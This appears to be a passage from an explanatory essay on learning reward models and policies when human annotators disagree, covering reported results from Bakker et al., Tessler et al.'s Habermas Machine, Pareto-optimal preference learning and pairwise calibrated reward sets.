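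Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to disagreement among annotators. When annotators disagree about a pair, scoring either response far above the other makes some of their votes very improbable, so the fitted weights have to stay small. Pairs with large differences, or differences of a common kind, then have the most influence on those limited weights. A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy construct comparisons on which the best fit contradicts every annotator, both for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters.

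They also show how better data could prevent the failure. If the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, a weighted-sum reward increases with every change that all annotators like, including changes nobody compared. This requires at least two annotators with different directions of preference. Evenly spread directions are not enough if the lengths vary, but a developer can rescale the differences to equal length before fitting. However, the differences between ordinary chatbot responses will not point equally often in every direction.

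Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes but never reverses a unanimous preference. Their rule assumes that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce each annotator's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption and look for weights that reverse as few unanimous and majority preferences as possible. They tested the method on samples of 500 questions, where five people had each ranked four statements. Their method reversed 0.4% of unanimous preferences, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.2%. Both figures come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how either method would rank new responses.

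### Writing statements that divided groups accept

The rankings in that test came from Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, which studied whether a language model can write statements that a divided group will accept. Small groups in the United Kingdom were asked questions such as whether to lower speed limits, and each participant wrote a short opinion. A 70-billion-parameter language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements, and a reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each candidate. The system selected the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. It therefore treated each participant's agreement as an objective, whereas Tan and colleagues used attributes as objectives.

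Participants started on different sides in about half the rounds. In 40.8% of those rounds, everyone at least somewhat agreed with one of the system's statements. The statements also depended on whose opinions the model had read. When the researchers secretly left out some participants' opinions, those participants agreed about half a point less on a seven-point scale, although they rated the statements' quality about the same.

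In another experiment, participants rated the statements alongside the other group members' opinions. The best statement beat the best of those opinions 65% of the time. This is encouraging, but a compromise could pass the same test. In the earlier example, each annotator would usually prefer D to the other's choice but would still prefer his or her own choice to D. Bakker and colleagues did not compare the statements with the participants' own opinions.

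Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, came closer to making that comparison. Their system, the Habermas Machine, predicts how each participant would rank the candidate statements and holds a simulated election. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system writes and selects a revised one. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win participants' endorsement. The essay also points out that rankings avoid a weakness of averaging predicted agreement, which people could sway by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

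Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They preferred the revised statements to the first versions in about two thirds of cases. In a survey after each round, they chose the final group statement as the best expression of their current view 66.6% of the time, and their own original opinion 33.3%.

The 66.6% is the share of individual answers, not of unanimous groups. If answers within a group were independent, all five members would choose the statement only 13% of the time. In 30.1% of cases, participants also said that their view had moved closer to the group's, so the statement may have suited their new opinion better than their original one. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement because it describes the disagreement fairly.

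Nearly all the group statements were compromises on the main issue. When the researchers placed each text on a line from agreement to disagreement with the proposal, 96% of group statements fell between the most extreme opinions in the group. People on both sides may have accepted them because they gained something else, such as clearer reasoning or an exception that mattered to them. A chatbot response might settle a split between annotators the same way, by giving each side something the other doesn't mind.

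### Keeping several policies

If no achievable response suits both annotators, a developer can keep a separate policy for each. Finding suitable policies is hard when the votes are anonymous.

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) treats every vote as a separate objective. The method starts with many random reward functions or policies and puts the votes in random order. It removes the candidates that contradict the first vote, then those that contradict the second, and so on, skipping any vote that all the remaining candidates contradict. It keeps the last survivor and repeats the process with new orders until it has a full set. It then makes small random changes to the set and starts again. Because the order of conflicting votes varies between rounds, the survivors can represent different groups.

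The paper proves that if votes contain no noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal with respect to the votes. But a Pareto-optimal policy need not be the best one for any group. Suppose two groups disagree about ten pairs, with the first always choosing the longer response and the second always choosing the shorter. There are 1,024 ways to choose a winner for every pair, and all are Pareto-optimal, because changing any winner contradicts votes that were satisfied before. Only two match a real group's preferences, and the rest mix the two groups' choices. Limiting the reward function's complexity can rule out some of these mixtures, but anonymous votes are not enough to tell which mixed patterns belong to real groups, as Oh and Shah's two populations demonstrate.

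Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem, a grid world, simulated robots, and language-model data with unlabelled votes on helpfulness and harmlessness. They report that it served the hidden groups better than the methods they compared it with. Real votes also contain noise, so the method could keep a policy that satisfies a few accidental votes but suits nobody.

Halpern and colleagues aim to match the annotators' vote shares instead of recovering the groups. They learn a distribution over reward functions, which is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that favour a response equals the share of annotators who do. For example, if annotators split evenly between A and B, half the reward functions should favour A. The method adds reward functions one at a time and trains each to reduce the remaining error. A developer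 can then train a policy for each reward function and either let users choose a policy, select one at random for each request, or combine the policies' answers in a single response.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. Halpern and colleagues prove that a set can achieve an average squared error of ε with a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε. They also prove that extreme functions can be removed while keeping the error bounded, but the bound is loose. With an initial error of 0.01 and one permitted setting, it allows the error to rise to 0.36, whereas predicting an even split for every pair would never produce an error above 0.25.

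In their experiments, the sets were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function. That is a low standard, because any single function favours one response completely and so has an error of 0.25 on an evenly split pair. Calibration on A and B also doesn't show whether annotator 2 would prefer C to B, because a function with annotator 2's weights favours B over A in either case.

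### Testing a third response on the annotators

A developer with a candidate response C can ask each annotator to compare it with the response they chose earlier. If annotator 1 chose A and annotator 2 chose B, annotator 1 compares C with A and annotator 2 compares C with B.

Comparing the candidate with the other annotator's choice would be misleading. In case 1, each annotator picks the compromise D over the other's choice 71% of the time, but over their own choice only 29% of the time.

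Neither Bakker et al. nor Tessler et al. ran this test on split votes over chatbot responses. Tessler et al.'s survey comes closest, because it asked people to choose between the group statement and their own original opinion.

One answer from each annotator would not be enough to tell whether C satisfies both. In case 1, C is better for both, but only by 0.2, so each picks it 55% of the time and both pick it only 30% of the time. In case 2, both pick it 8% of the time. With many annotators of each type, rejecting a bad candidate takes far fewer votes than confirming a slightly better one. About 25 votes from people like annotator 2 in case 2 would show clearly that they prefer B to C, while showing that 55% is more than half would take about 400.

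Some of the annotators' earlier choices are also accidental. In case 2, people like annotator 2 pick A 14% of the time, and since they don't care about layout, they would find C exactly as good as A. Their answers would make C look more acceptable than it is. The developer should therefore repeat the original comparison on another day and use a response as the reference only if the annotator chose it both times. Editing all three responses to the same standard would also help, so that C doesn't win merely because it is better written.
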